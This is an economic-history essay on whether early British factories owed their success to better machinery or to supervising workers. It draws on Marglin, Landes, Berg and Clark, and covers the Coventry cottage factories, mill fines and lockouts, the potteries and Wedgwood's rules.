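John Wyatt and Lewis Paul built a roller spinning machine around 1740, about thirty years before Arkwright took up machine spinning, but failed to make a business of it. Marglin follows Ure in blaming their failure on poor discipline among workers. One of their licensees complained that half his people had not come to work. In 1743, Wyatt found only four frames working regularly in a mill at Northampton, because there were seldom enough workers for a fifth. If their machine was as good as Arkwright's, as the historian Paul Mantoux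 believed, then Arkwright's contribution must have been his ability to manage people.

The letters show that attendance was a serious problem. But no model of the machine survives, so we can't check whether the differences were as trifling as Mantoux thought, and small differences in a spinning machine could decide whether the thread broke. The Northampton manager hung a handkerchief over each machine as a prize for the girl who did most, and a colleague reported that the girls then did as much in four days as they had previously done in a week. If that was a six-day week, daily output rose by half, but the firm still failed. Landes's view that nothing succeeds until the machine is good enough can explain this, but it is also hard to test without the machine.

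Gott's factory is a better case for Marglin, because we know what was in it. Gott was rich and had steam power on the premises, yet his workers spun and wove by hand for 25 years. He did use steam for scribbling, a rough first combing of the wool, and for fulling, which thickens the finished cloth. Marglin replies that these had normally been a separate trade, so Gott could have left the spinning and weaving in the cottages. Landes says that similar workshops in the West Country were nearly always attached to processes that needed power or heat, and that their jennies had around 80 spindles, more than a cottage worker could afford. Some employers had men turning the wheels, a few of them blind. If Gott's jennies were also this big, Marglin is wrong to say that factory and cottage used the same technology for spinning, though his argument would still hold for the looms.

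There is no such doubt about the handloom sheds, since weavers used the same loom there as at home. Marglin's account explains why an employer would pay for a building to house the looms, which Landes's does not, but it does not explain why so few employers did. According to the history of handloom weaving that Marglin relies on, sheds were never anything like the main form of organisation. The obvious compromise is that supervision was worth something, but usually less than it cost until the machines improved. Neither essay measures how much it was worth.

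### Berg and the forms in between

Berg criticises both men for describing a single path from cottage to factory. In her view, manufacturers combined machines, hand work, central workshops and outwork in almost every possible way, and the most profitable combination depended on the local labour supply, credit and who controlled the market.

The Yorkshire woollen clothiers, for example, used powered machinery without having an employer. These small masters worked at home with their families, but scribbling and fulling required a powered mill. Some of them built one together, and others used mills that landowners had built to attract tenants. Landes notes that Lord Dartmouth owned nineteen of these in 1805. This arrangement survived until the last quarter of the nineteenth century, so it was much more than a brief delay in the move to factories. Nearby worsted manufacturers, who had more capital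 and already employed many outworkers, moved to factories much sooner.

Berg acknowledges the faults of these alternatives. The clothiers stayed in business partly by overworking their own families. In Birmingham, big firms dominated the small ones from at least the early nineteenth century. Sheffield's "little masters" multiplied when trade was bad, and a few merchants largely dictated how they lived. Many of these people were under someone else's control even though none had an overseer. This counts against Marglin's hope that small-scale production would free workers from hierarchy, as Landes also pointed out.

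She criticises Landes's belief that the new machines were irresistible just as strongly. On the eve of the French Revolution, England had 20,000 jennies, 9,000 mules and 200 mills of Arkwright's type. France had fewer than 900 jennies, eight such mills and no mules, although French manufacturers could see the machines' advantages. Cheaper labour in France may partly explain the difference, but if so, the machines were superior only where wages were high enough.

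Landes was also wrong to say that the early machines met virtually no resistance. A crowd destroyed Hargreaves's first jenny in 1767. In 1779 rioters attacked ten factories, including a mill at Birkacre partly owned by Arkwright, and his neighbours collected 1,500 guns and a battery of cannon to defend Cromford. Petitioners at the time complained that while the jennies were "in the Hands of the Poor", the patent machines were generally in those of the rich. Landes's account leaves out this concern about who owned the machines. But the petitioners and other hand workers mainly feared losing their work, and Marglin's account of discipline explains that fear no better than Landes's does.

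Berg's main criticism of Marglin is that he concentrates on the factory and largely neglects the machine. A water frame set the pace of work without an overseer's help. In a mill like Arkwright's, it is therefore hard to tell how much of the extra output came from better technology and how much from control, because the same machine provided both.

### What was left to measure

In 1984 Marglin conceded that the capitalist's main contribution is organising ability, which is close to what Landes would say two years later. But he added that production needs this ability only because capitalists have imposed a form of organisation that depends on it. He also admitted that he had underestimated how much control workers could keep inside a factory. Landes replied that most of this control belonged to a small group of highly skilled workers, and that employers spent much of the next century trying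 to replace them with machines.

In a 1991 essay that Langlois discusses, Marglin argued that people's answers to the question depend on their ideology. Mainstream economists assume that whatever survives in a market is the best system available, while radicals assume that things could have turned out differently. Langlois agrees that preconceptions matter, but thinks the question can still be discussed. He is also unconvinced by Marglin's claim that the worker "has no choice". This was literally true of a parish apprentice, but hardly of a free adult in Manchester, unless all the mills there offered the same terms.

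Employers sometimes gathered hand workers together to supervise them, so a central power source was not the only reason to do it. Landes never really denied this. But Marglin's claim that the factory's success had "little or nothing to do with" superior machinery does not hold for cotton spinning. Hand-powered workshops existed for decades without displacing cottage industry, while machine spinning displaced it within a generation or two.

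The value of supervision itself remained unknown. Marglin admitted that he had found no comprehensive estimate of even the number of handlooms in sheds. Landes accepted American census evidence that larger hand workshops were more efficient, but noted that it did not explain why. Comparing supervised and unsupervised workers on the same machine would help only if the comparison included their hours as well as their output. If the supervised weavers produced more cloth only because they worked longer, Marglin would be right about where the advantage came from.

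## Coventry silk weaving: steam power in the home

In the 1850s several hundred households in Coventry ran steam-driven looms at home. They wove silk ribbon, the city's main trade for about a century. A shared engine turned a shaft that ran through the top floors of a row of houses, and the weavers paid rent for the power. These workshops were known as cottage factories.

These weavers had steam power without supervision, while Coventry's large ribbon factories had both. The city therefore came close to a real test of which one the factory depended on. Home weaving should have survived if it was central power, but not if it was supervision.

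### Shafts through the top floors

Coventry's better-off weavers owned their looms and worked with their families in topshops, top-floor rooms with very large windows. In Hillfields, a suburb begun in 1828, some topshops had room for three looms. According to the Victoria County History's *The City of Coventry* (1969), factory workers lived in the slum courts these families had left, so working at home was also a matter of social standing.

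For a long time steam hardly threatened Coventry's home weavers. Four steam factories opened in the area in the 1830s and failed, and in 1836 the city had only 53 power looms. Wilde (1970) explains in *Growth, Decline and Locational Change in the English Silk Industry* that power looms could not handle delicate silk yarn well until the 1840s. The first cottage factories, from 1847, were makeshift, with one engine driving shafts through a row of existing topshops. By 1860 there were 383 cottage factories, each with two to six power looms. Together they had between 1,000 and 1,500 looms, roughly half of Coventry's total, while the city's fifteen large factories had about 1,250.

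Two builders then designed whole terraces around an engine. In 1857 the ribbon firm J. & J. Cash built 46 houses beside the Coventry Canal for weavers it employed. Each house had about 55 square metres of living space, with a 25-square-metre workshop above (*Cash's One Hundred Cottage Factory*, 2019). The weaver climbed a ladder to his looms, and a trapdoor closed behind him. In 1858 and 1859 Eli Green built 67 houses along three streets in Hillfields, with a central engine. His weavers paid rent for the house, the workshop and the power, and were paid for the ribbons they made (Historic England, *Working from Home*, 2020).

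In *Capital Volume One*, Marx describes how the weavers rented steam power, though he doesn't give the price. They paid for power by the loom and owed the rent every week, whether or not the looms were working. Some owned their looms, while others hired them or were buying them on credit.

The rent for steam power was fixed, so it added more to the cost of each piece of ribbon in slack weeks. A weaver with his own hand loom didn't have this expense. Suppose, with invented figures, that power costs two shillings a week for each loom. That adds threepence to the cost of each piece if the loom produces eight, but a shilling if the weaver has orders for only two.

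The cottage factories also gave up some of the cheap labour that had made putting-out attractive. A shaft could carry power only a short distance, so the weavers had to live in town next to the engine, while village weavers kept using hand looms. If the cottage factories did lose to the large ones, rent and location could explain it as well as the lack of an overseer could.

Otherwise the trade worked as before. Merchants and manufacturers still supplied the weavers with materials and patterns and paid them the usual outdoor piece rates (Jones 1987, *Technology, Transaction Costs, and the Transition to Factory Production*). The engine must have limited the hours in which a weaver could use his looms, but nobody supervised him while he worked.

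### The list of prices

Those piece rates came from a list of prices agreed between weavers and manufacturers. The large factories could pay weekly wages instead. According to an official report of 1840, cited by Jones, one Coventry factory paid its weavers more per week than they would normally have earned by the piece, but only if they wove a minimum length of ribbon well above the usual weekly amount. It also gave them assistants to tend and clean the warp threads. The investigator concluded that the owner was paying less per piece than the list required, which suggests why weekly wages appealed to the large factories. The weavers disliked the system even though they earned more, and the factory had strikes.

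This resembles Marglin's weaving-shed example, in which workers earn more per week but less per yard, although here the assistants account for some of the extra output. The weavers' dislike of the system suggests that the higher weekly wage did not make up for the harder work. They may also have worried that the system would destroy the list.

Power looms made the quarrel over pay worse. According to the Victoria County History, cottage weavers could not compete with the large factories even with steam power, so they demanded that the list of piece rates replace weekly wages again. Long strikes nearly crippled the six leading factory owners, five of whom gave in, and manufacturers stopped building large factories. The number of looms in homes in 1860 therefore partly reflects the weavers' bargaining power.

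Under a common piece rate, the owners could still have got more ribbon out of each loom and so spread the cost of the loom and engine over more output. They fought the list of piece rates hard anyway, so paying less per piece was probably a large part of what they hoped to gain from the factory.

Wilde also judges the cottage factory less efficient than the large mill, and thinks it spread for social rather than economic reasons. Neither Wilde nor Jones compares the output of a loom in a topshop with that of a similar loom in a factory. Both draw on J. M. Prest's book *The Industrial Revolution in Coventry* (1960) for their accounts of the cottage factories, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had used separate sources. A factory inspector named Baker, an enthusiast for cottage factories, suggested by contrast in 1860 that they were displacing the larger silk factories.

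### The treaty with France

Britain banned French ribbons until 1826 and then taxed them. A trade treaty removed the remaining 15% duty in 1860, when Eli Green's houses were only a year or two old. Thousands of weavers were already out of work that year. The 44 largest manufacturers abandoned the list of prices, and every weaver within fifteen miles of the city went on strike. The strikers gave in early in 1861, but there was no work to return to. By 1865 fifty manufacturers had gone bankrupt.

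The defeat of the cottage factories was less decisive than Marx makes it sound. He writes that their struggle with the factory proper lasted more than 12 years and ended in the complete ruin of 300 cottage factories. Wilde finds that they lingered for a considerable time because people had already put money into them. Large mills had taken over what remained of the trade by the start of the twentieth century.

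The large factories also suffered from the treaty. Wilde's figures allow a comparison with Lancashire, where powered silk weaving was done in large mills.

| | Warwickshire (including Coventry) | Lancashire | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Jobs in silk mills, late-1850s peak to 1860s low** | −35% | −35% | −34% |
| **Silk workers outside mills, 1861 to 1871** | −48% | −49% | −48% |
| **Power looms in silk mills, 1861 to 1867** | −32% | 0% | −1% |

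The official returns counted cottage factories as mills, so the first and third rows include them. Employment fell by almost the same proportion in Lancashire as in Warwickshire, which makes it hard to blame the cottage factories for the collapse in Coventry. Lancashire's large mills did not save its silk workers' jobs, which casts doubt on the Victoria County History's view that a steady growth of large factories would have saved the ribbon trade.

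The loom figures are more favourable to the large mills. Warwickshire lost almost a third of its power looms, while Lancashire kept nearly all of its looms. But Warwickshire made ribbons and Lancashire mainly made broad cloth, so they faced different competition. Warwickshire also had 2,021 power looms in 1870, almost as many as in 1861, although it is unclear how many were in homes.

Working in a factory did not protect silk workers' jobs. The Cotswold mills that twisted silk into yarn for Coventry's weavers lost 83% of their jobs between 1856 and 1867.

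Coventry's French competitors were mostly home weavers on low wages. France still had 60,000 silk hand looms and 30,600 power looms in 1900, according to Econlib's *The Silk Manufacture, continued*. If French weavers could undersell Coventry's factories from home, the decline of the cottage factories is poor evidence that weaving needed supervision.

Even if the cottage weavers had been just as efficient, a slump would also have hurt them first, because large manufacturers gave work to outsiders only when they had more than their own employees could handle. An owner who had already paid for looms and an engine had good reason to keep them running, while the cottage weaver still owed rent for his power.

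Cash's may be the most useful case, because the same firm tried both systems in the same building. Historic England's *64 to 94, Cash's Lane*, the official listing of the terrace, records that the separate topshops became one large factory in 1862. The weavers already had steam power, so the firm must have seen some other advantage in bringing them together. Supervision is an obvious possibility, but the Science Museum Group's *J. & J. Cash Ltd* says the firm responded to the treaty by switching to frillings, commemorative silks, woven labels and name tapes, which may have suited a different layout. The weavers had also just lost a strike and were in a poor position to object, so Marglin could reasonably argue that the firm took control of the work as soon as it could.

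### Why silk throwing moved first

Jones studies the whole British silk industry from 1700 to 1870. He compares technology, exploitation and savings in transaction costs (here, the costs of organising dispersed work) as explanations for the move to factories, and concludes that technology was mainly responsible.

His evidence covers both throwing, which means twisting raw silk into yarn, and weaving. Throwing began to move into mills early in the eighteenth century. Thomas Lombe set up his machinery at Derby, on the site of a failed silk mill, while the rest of the industry still consisted of craft workshops and putting-out. Weavers continued to work at home for more than a century after that. In 1838 London had about 10,500 silk looms, and 97% of them belonged to families with five looms or fewer.

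The move to factory weaving followed the power loom. British silk factories had 1,714 power looms in 1835, and Wilde counts 10,635 in English silk factories in 1861. The number of English silk workers outside the mills fell from about 94,000 in 1851 to 35,000 in 1871. Some manufacturers had put hand looms in factories before power weaving spread, but by 1850 every silk-weaving factory had at least some power looms.

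Silk throwing moved into factories long before weaving did, and this gap is the strongest support for Jones's conclusion. Silk was expensive at both stages, and a merchant who sent it out to people's homes risked theft and bad work. If those risks had been decisive, weaving should have moved into factories at about the same time as throwing. The obvious difference is that throwsters had suitable machines much earlier. Manufacturers also still let weavers take silk home even though it was well worth stealing, which is further evidence against theft as a main cause of the factory.

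Jones's evidence on throwing also weakens Williamson's argument about quality. When foreign competition increased after 1826, throwsters ran their machines faster without hiring more people to mind them. The yarn came out with knots and blemishes, which slowed the weavers down and spoiled some of the finished cloth. These workers were already under one roof, where an overseer could have caught bad work. But supervision could not correct the owners' own decision to put speed ahead of quality.

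Even if the power loom explains when weaving moved into factories, supervision could still explain part of why those factories were profitable. Jones's comparison is good evidence about timing, but it doesn't measure how much more weavers produced because they were supervised.

### How much Coventry can prove

Langlois concludes from the cottage factories that central power could coexist with putting-out, if perhaps only barely. The evidence supports at least that much, since weavers ran power looms at home for years, and enough of them wanted to that builders put up new houses for the purpose. The need for a central engine therefore cannot by itself explain factories in ribbon weaving, but the cost of the engine and looms still might, because someone had to pay it.

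Coventry is very weak evidence on whether technology or supervision mattered more. It is one industry in one city, and the treaty removed the duty before the purpose-built cottage factories had operated for even a few years under normal trade. We don't know whether they would have lasted if the duty had stayed.

Okazaki (2017) separated the effect of the factory from that of power looms more cleanly, using data on the Japanese fabric industry in the early twentieth century. A factory worker was 2.46 times as productive as an outworker. Moving from putting-out to the factory had almost as large an effect as replacing every hand loom with a power loom.

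That is a much bigger role for organisation than we would expect from Jones's conclusion. But moving people into a factory changes more than their supervision. They may work longer hours or divide up the tasks differently, and the people who take factory jobs may differ from those who stay at home. If many outworkers also farmed, for example, output per worker would be higher in the factory even if everyone wove at the same speed.

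## Weaving sheds and potteries: did discipline raise output?

The Japanese figures do not show how much of the gap came from factory discipline. The economist Gregory Clark tried to measure this for Britain in his 1994 journal article, which he later adapted for students as the UC Davis chapter. The rules for piece workers puzzled him most.

### Five minutes late

Of the 32 Belfast linen mills of the 1890s, 29 fined workers for minor lateness, and five minutes could cost a piece worker up to an hour's wages. One mill locked latecomers out, fined them about 2% of their weekly wage and cancelled the 8% bonus they might have earned that week. In some Lancashire weaving sheds, temporary weavers turned up each morning and took over the looms of anyone who was late. At one shed, a weaver who came five minutes late lost her looms for the day.

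Pollard, in *Factory Discipline in the Industrial Revolution*, puts the typical fine at sixpence to two shillings, or between two hours' and a day's wages, and thinks employers meant it to hurt. A Stockport mill fined workers five shillings for swearing, singing or being drunk. Some mills locked the doors of individual workrooms as well as the gates. At John Marshall's flax mills in 1821, even an overseer lost his job if he talked to anybody during working hours or strayed "a yard out of his ground".

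Rewards were much rarer than punishments. In 1833 a government commission asked factory owners how they made children obey. Pollard counted 575 answers that named a punishment or other deterrent, usually dismissal, and 34 that named a reward or kindness. Many owners were mainly anxious to deny beating anyone, so he thinks the answers leaned towards methods that sounded respectable, which makes the imbalance more striking.

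Piece rates did not make rules unnecessary either. About 47% of the workers in 225 cotton mills were on piecework in 1833, and by the middle of the century every textile factory had fixed hours and a strict code of conduct. One early cotton mill fined somebody for "Terrifying S. Pearson with her ugly face" and fined others for dancing.

An owner could measure the cloth each weaver made, so it is hard to see what he gained from discipline. Clark cites a weaving shed in 1923 where 13 experienced weavers worked the same hours on the same type of cloth, with three looms each. Over a month, the best weaver produced 93% of what her looms could make and the worst produced 70%. The best could have started two and a half hours later every day and still matched the worst. A mill that punished lateness could therefore punish some of its most productive workers.

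### The employer's clock

Most home workers organised their day around the task. Thompson contrasts this with timed labour, where an employer buys hours and has to see that nobody wastes them. Clocks made timed labour much easier to enforce, though they were not strictly necessary, and they spread slowly. Most English parishes probably had a church clock by 1600. Household clocks became more accurate after clockmakers adopted the pendulum in 1658, but a plain longcase clock made in Wrexham a century later still cost between £2 and £2 15s, a price no labourer could have considered.

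By 1797 enough people owned clocks and watches that the prime minister, William Pitt, tried to tax them, but the tax was impossible to collect and lasted less than a year. Thompson notes that timepieces became common just as industry began to need people to work at the same times. Birth (2022), in *Capital flows, itinerant laborers, and time*, considers this account incomplete, partly because he thinks Thompson misunderstood how pre-industrial societies viewed time.

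A few employers had enforced clock time much earlier. In about 1700, the Crowley ironworks had a code of rules more than 100,000 words long. A monitor recorded when each day worker came and went, to the minute, and deducted any time spent drinking, smoking, singing, reading the news or quarrelling. Only the monitor's clock counted, because some clerks had been arriving by slow clocks and going home by fast ones.

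Masters in the early textile mills cheated workers by altering the clocks. A witness from Dundee said that masters often put the factory clocks forward in the morning and back at night, and that workers were afraid to carry a watch. At another mill, the master confiscated a man's watch because the man had told other workers the time. Workers eventually accepted clock time and argued instead about how many hours they should work.

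Crowley paid his day workers for their time, so he lost an hour's wages when one of them spent an hour in the alehouse. That was reason enough to employ a monitor, but it does not explain the locked gates in Belfast, where piece workers earned nothing while absent.

### Coordination or coercion

People at the time usually said that a mill needed discipline because its work was connected. Pollard quotes a witness who compared the mill worker with a dressmaker. If a dressmaker gets up for fresh air, her seam falls a little behind and nobody else has to wait, but in a cotton mill the machinery keeps running and someone has to attend to it. Ashworth, a cotton manufacturer, said that a labourer who lays down his spade idles capital worth eighteen pence, while a worker who leaves the mill idles capital that cost £100,000.

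Ashworth's remark would be true only if one absence stopped the whole mill. An owner can prevent that by keeping stocks of half-finished goods, which Williamson counted among the costs of letting people work at their own pace. Discipline is worthwhile only if those stocks, and the longer opening hours that irregular workers need, cost enough to justify it.

Clark tests this coordination account against the coercion account, in which discipline was profitable because it got extra effort out of workers. The two accounts differ in four predictions.

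| | Coordination | Coercion |
|---|---|---|
| **Effort on a given machine** | The same on average | Higher |
| **Main saving** | Smaller stocks and shorter opening hours | Lower capital cost per piece |
| **Fines** | About equal to the cost of the offence | Higher than the cost of the offence |
| **Where discipline appears** | Where irregular work would require costly stocks | Where each worker uses a lot of fixed capital |

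Discipline that serves only to coordinate workers should leave their average effort roughly unchanged. Suppose a weaver on piece rates pays the full cost of her loom and decides that an eleventh hour of weaving is not worth the money. If an owner insists on that hour, the cloth she weaves in it will not cover the extra pay she wants for it. In a competitive labour market, she can go to an owner who does not insist. An owner who only needs people to keep in step will therefore choose roughly the hours they would have chosen themselves. If average effort rose, he must have had another reason for imposing discipline.

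### When the loom is expensive

The prediction about fixed capital comes from the same wage equation as before:

w = v·e − F

The wage (w) is what the worker's effort is worth, less the weekly cost of her machine (F). Suppose each unit of effort is worth one shilling (v) and discipline raises her effort (e) by a third, from 40 units to 53.3. The percentage rise in her wage depends on the cost of her machine.

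| Weekly cost of machine (F) | Wage without discipline | Wage with discipline | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0s** | 40s | 53.3s | 33% |
| **10s** | 30s | 43.3s | 44% |
| **20s** | 20s | 33.3s | 67% |

Workers disliked discipline, so they wanted extra pay for accepting it. If they demanded 60% more pay, the owner could afford it only when the machine cost 20 shillings. With the cheaper machines, he would lose his workers to an employer who did not impose discipline.

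These invented wages fall as the machine becomes more expensive because the example holds v fixed. A real owner would buy the more expensive machine only if it made each unit of effort more valuable. Discipline depends on how large F is compared with the wage.

At Henry Houldsworth's cotton factory in Manchester in 1795, hand spinners on piece rates did little on Monday and Tuesday and then worked extra long hours. By 1816 he was enforcing a strict 75-hour week in his powered mills in Scotland, but he still let the women who picked cotton without machinery come and go as they liked. He explained that steadiness in hand spinners was "not of the same importance" because they used much less capital than power spinners.

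### What Clark measured

Nobody recorded effort, so Clark inferred it from pay. A piece worker's weekly output is her weekly wage divided by her piece rate. In the early nineteenth century, factory workers earned about 17% more per piece and about 60% more per week than workers using the same technique at home or in workshops. This implies that their weekly output was about 37% higher (1.60 / 1.17 = 1.37). Clark puts the increase at about a third, which matches the lower end of his 56% to 66% range for the weekly premium.

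Clark's estimate measures output per week, so it counts longer hours as more effort. He reckons that people keeping to the traditional hours of the hand trades would have worked 45 to 53 hours a week in the mills, which required 60 to 70. That difference is itself about a third, so his estimate is compatible with nobody working any faster. It also fits Marglin's argument that factories mainly got more hours out of people.

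Clark imagines two weaving mills to estimate what coordination was worth. At Arkwright Mills, everybody works the same 66 hours a week. At Freedom Mills, each weaver must produce the same amount of cloth each week, but the building stays open for 79.2 hours, so she can take a day off or arrive up to 2.2 hours late every morning.

Because of this, Freedom Mills needs more hours of supervision, more coal and engine time, and larger stocks between stages. The extra stocks never have to exceed 13.2 hours' work at any stage, because no weaver can get further ahead of another than that. For a typical nineteenth-century weaving mill, these costs together came to about 3% of wages, so avoiding them would not save an owner enough to pay 17% more per piece.

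Getting more cloth from each loom saves much more. Clark thinks it would have let a weaving mill pay up to 25% more per piece, but that seems high for the early mills. He puts capital costs in power weaving at 35% of wages by 1840. If a disciplined weaver earned 20 shillings, the capital she used cost 7 shillings and she produced 27 shillings of value. Without discipline she would have produced a quarter less, or 20.25 shillings, leaving 13.25 shillings for her wage after the same capital cost.

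On these figures, discipline raises the weekly wage the mill can afford by 51%, and the wage per piece by 13%. That is a little less than workers were getting. The mill could afford to pay 25% more per piece if its capital costs were about 60% of wages. Capital costs were higher in power spinning, and may have been in later weaving mills. In the weaving mills of 1840, the gain from discipline was probably close to the extra pay workers required to accept it.

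The fines are stronger evidence. A typical fine for coming five minutes late was two hours' wages. If capital costs were 35% of wages, five minutes of idle machinery cost the owner less than two minutes' pay. The fine would have matched that cost only if the owner caught about one latecomer in 70, but with a locked gate he would have caught nearly all of them.

Clark makes the same point with an imaginary contract that lets workers arrive up to an hour late and make up the time in the evening. Even if only a tenth of them used it and had to cover the whole cost of keeping the mill open, each would owe about nine minutes' pay for every hour.

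The money alone could explain high fines, but not the lockouts. Pollard notes that an employer who kept the fines had an extra reason to impose them. But an owner who shuts out a weaver for two hours because she was five minutes late leaves her looms idle for much longer than her lateness would have, unless somebody else is waiting to use them. A lockout makes sense only if he expects the threat to change how people behave on other days.

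Silk weavers in Derby estimated that someone who worked continuously for factory hours would produce 48% more than the average hard worker free of discipline. In the early twentieth century, experimenters in Britain compared the same people's output under different rules. Eight piece workers on fixed hours produced 7.6% more on days when they had to keep silent, and another experiment with silence found a gain of 6.7%. Ten piece workers who took turns working alone produced 36.4% more when isolated.

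The workers hated both the silence and the isolation. These experiments are useful because better workers can't have caused the increase, but they involved very few people and tested only one part of discipline. The isolation experiment may be better evidence that company distracts workers than that an overseer raises output.

### Pots and pins

If the main purpose of discipline was coordination, potteries should have needed it badly. A piece of earthenware could pass through 29 pairs of hands between raw clay and packing crate. Some people worked in teams, such as the thrower who shaped a pot and the runner who carried it to the drying oven, but a large factory still had at least 20 separate groups that depended on one another's work.

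Clark compares trades by dividing N, the number of stages, by b, wages as a share of the value of output. More stages mean more piles of unfinished goods, and a lower b means each pile is worth more relative to the wage bill. If a factory keeps a week's stock at every stage, N/b is the value of all that stock as a multiple of weekly wages.

| | Power weaving | Potteries |
|---|---|---|
| **Stages (N)** | 3.5 | 20 |
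| **Wages as a share of output (b)** | 0.112 | 0.5 |
| **N/b** | 31 | 40 |
| **Cost of extra stocks without discipline** | 1.2% of wages | 1.6% of wages |
| **Fixed capital per worker** | Large | Very small |
| **Discipline** | Strict by about 1850 | Loose into the twentieth century |

Irregular work cost the potteries at least as much as it would have cost a weaving mill, but their owners tolerated it. In the 1840s some potteries were open 84 hours a week, although their workers probably worked no more than 60 to 63. A factory inspector reported in 1908 that potteries had "hardly any supervision", and a potter said in 1931 that he and his colleagues still had no set time for starting or stopping.

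Pin factories, like potteries, did not impose discipline. Pin making had 14 stages, simple hand machinery and an N/b of 28, close to that of power weaving. In Warrington in 1843, pin workers came and went as they pleased, and fewer than half were at work on Mondays. Many pin and pottery workers were women and children, so men's ability to resist discipline cannot alone explain its absence from these trades.

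Clark also discusses coal mining, where fixed capital cost only 20% to 25% as much as wages. Most of that capital was in the shaft, the winding engine and the underground roads. If every hewer had cut a third more coal, the engine could not have lifted the extra, so making each man work harder would not have spread the cost of the mine over more coal.

These comparisons are strong evidence against coordination as the main reason for discipline. They are less conclusive about fixed capital, because trades with costly machines usually also had an engine. Thompson quotes a former potter who thought the engine was what mattered. The potter wrote in 1903 that people would have learned to work regularly if an engine had started every Monday morning at six.

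Sheffield's cutlery grinders rented places at powered wheels and kept their own hours. They are an exception to both explanations, because neither an engine nor costly equipment led to discipline there, although their rent was nearly as large relative to wages as the cost of capital in power weaving. The rent may have had the same effect as discipline, since a grinder who stayed at home still had to pay it.

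### Wedgwood at Etruria

Josiah Wedgwood tried to bring discipline to the potteries in the eighteenth century. At his Etruria works in Staffordshire, he demanded punctuality, fixed hours and cleanliness, banned drinking, and fined people two shillings and sixpence for throwing things or leaving fires burning overnight. Thompson, drawing on McKendrick's *Josiah Wedgwood and Factory Discipline* (1961), credits him with the first recorded system of clocking in.

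Under Clark's theory, this should not have been profitable, because pottery used so little fixed capital. However, Wedgwood's written instructions were fairly mild. In about 1780 he told the clerk of the works to notice people who came on time and encourage them with presents. The clerk was to warn latecomers repeatedly. If they kept coming late, workers paid by time would lose pay only for the time they missed, and piece workers would be sent away until breakfast. Deducting pay only for lost time is close to what the coordination account predicts. Wedgwood later added a two-shilling fine for anyone who forced a way past the lodge after the permitted time.

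He also had limited success. In 1772 he complained that his men would go to the Wakes, the local holiday, even if they were sure to go to the devil the next day. He had threatened them, and wrote that he would have "thrash'd them right heartily" if he could. In 1776 they took four days off in one week for the Wakes, despite his promise of a long Christmas holiday. Thompson thinks the potters returned to many of their old ways once Wedgwood was no longer there to watch them.

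Wedgwood, an unusually determined employer, imposed some discipline at Etruria without expensive machines, but this doesn't show that discipline raised output. His rules about care, cleanliness and waste suggest that he was at least partly concerned with the quality of the pots. Pollard lists quality and preventing theft among the general purposes of discipline, and neither of Clark's accounts gives them much of a role. An owner who wants fine work may supervise people closely even when their tools are cheap.

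Other pottery owners wanted regular attendance too. In 1853 and 1854 they had workers fined or imprisoned for neglecting work, often on Mondays and Tuesdays. Potters were on annual contracts, so employers could treat a missed Monday as a breach. Despite the prosecutions, in 1863 official investigators were still reporting that potters missed these days. The owners evidently cared about lost time, but perhaps not enough to pay the higher wages that a disciplined workforce would have demanded, when prosecution was cheaper.

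### Hiring a boss

If discipline was profitable because it got more out of expensive machines, it is still unclear why workers needed it. Freedom Mills could have set a weekly quota equal to Arkwright Mills' output and let workers choose when to meet it. It could also have charged a high rent for the loom and paid more per piece, which would have rewarded hard work without any rules.

Clark's 1994 article argues that workers could not discipline themselves. Five more minutes in bed on Tuesday makes no noticeable difference to Saturday's pay, and neither do the next five, so a worker can make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable and still be disappointed on payday. Clark compares her to a dieter, who never sees the effect of one more bite. A large fine makes the five minutes expensive immediately. In this sense, Clark argues, workers hired capitalists to discipline them.

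Langlois mentions teams of bargemen in pre-revolutionary China who hired an overseer to whip them, because each man could otherwise leave the pulling to the others. In Clark's theory, a similar problem arises within a single worker, who puts off work one day and has to do it on another.

The outworker's week fits the theory fairly well. Someone who idled on Monday and worked through Friday night appears to have been putting off unpleasant work until a deadline forced him to do it. But this does not show that he regretted the delay, since he may have enjoyed his free Monday and thought it worth the long Friday night. Thompson wonders whether alternating between hard work and idleness is a natural human rhythm, and notes that many self-employed people still work this way.

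Not every worker lacked self-control, either. Clark's own figures include a group of 20 knitters in a workshop in 1854 whose individual output varied by only 9.4% from week to week without factory discipline. A mill that rented out its looms should have suited such people, who could have earned factory wages there without factory rules. If only some workers lacked self-control, Clark's theory does not explain why such mills did not survive in weaving by employing the others.

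Clark calls his explanation speculation. He cannot test it with his wage figures, which measure what people did, not what they wished they had done. Economists have since tested the idea more directly by letting data-entry workers choose whether to accept penalties for low output.

### Other reasons for the extra output

The mills may simply have attracted or kept people who worked harder. The cotton firm McConnel and Kennedy regularly replaced spinners who were still absent two or three hours after work started on a Monday, and had staff turnover of about 100% a year. Houldsworth thought hand spinners so irregular that he wanted "a new set of hands" when he introduced machine spinning in Glasgow.

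Selection of this kind would raise average output even if discipline changed nobody's habits. It could also explain higher piece rates, since steady workers are worth more to an owner with expensive machines. The experiments with silence and isolation rule out selection only as an explanation of their own results. To rule it out for the mills, we would need data on the same weavers at home and then in the factory, which wage averages do not provide.

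Second jobs, which already make the Japanese figures doubtful, could also explain much of the British gap. Suppose a home weaver spends 48 hours a week at the loom and 16 on her smallholding, while a factory weaver spends all 64 at the loom. The factory weaver produces a third more cloth, although both work equally hard. Comparing weekly wages would also exaggerate the reward for discipline, because it leaves out what the home weaver grew.

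Clark replies that if expensive machines made it worthwhile to give up farming, workers who rented those machines would have done so without being disciplined. This is a good argument against the claim that factories needed rules to stop people farming. But it does not correct the estimate, because home workers who still had a smallholding would have produced less cloth each week, even if nobody needed discipline to give one up.

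Lazonick (1990), whose theory Langlois sets beside Clark's, gives a different reason for low effort. He thinks that workers had customary ideas about how hard they should work, and that no piece rate an owner could afford would have persuaded them to work much harder. They also had reason to fear that if they worked harder and earned more, the owner might cut the rate, leaving them with more work for the same money.

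That fear was realistic. Pollard mentions rate cutting at Etruria and at Soho, the Birmingham engineering works of Matthew Boulton and James Watt. *When Piece Rates Work* describes how workers often responded to such cuts by limiting their output. Lancashire cotton spinning was an exception. Employers and spinners there negotiated lists that fixed the piece rates, the employers kept to them, and the spinners did not hold back. This suggests people could choose to work hard under a piece rate if they trusted it to last.

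Distrust of employers explains why workers restricted output at least as well as weak self-control does, and it gives them a very different reason for disliking discipline. Clark sees the overseer as helping workers do what they want, while on Lazonick's account he may be overcoming their sensible defence against a pay cut. The 60% higher weekly wage shows that mill owners shared some of the gain, but workers could not be sure beforehand that they would.

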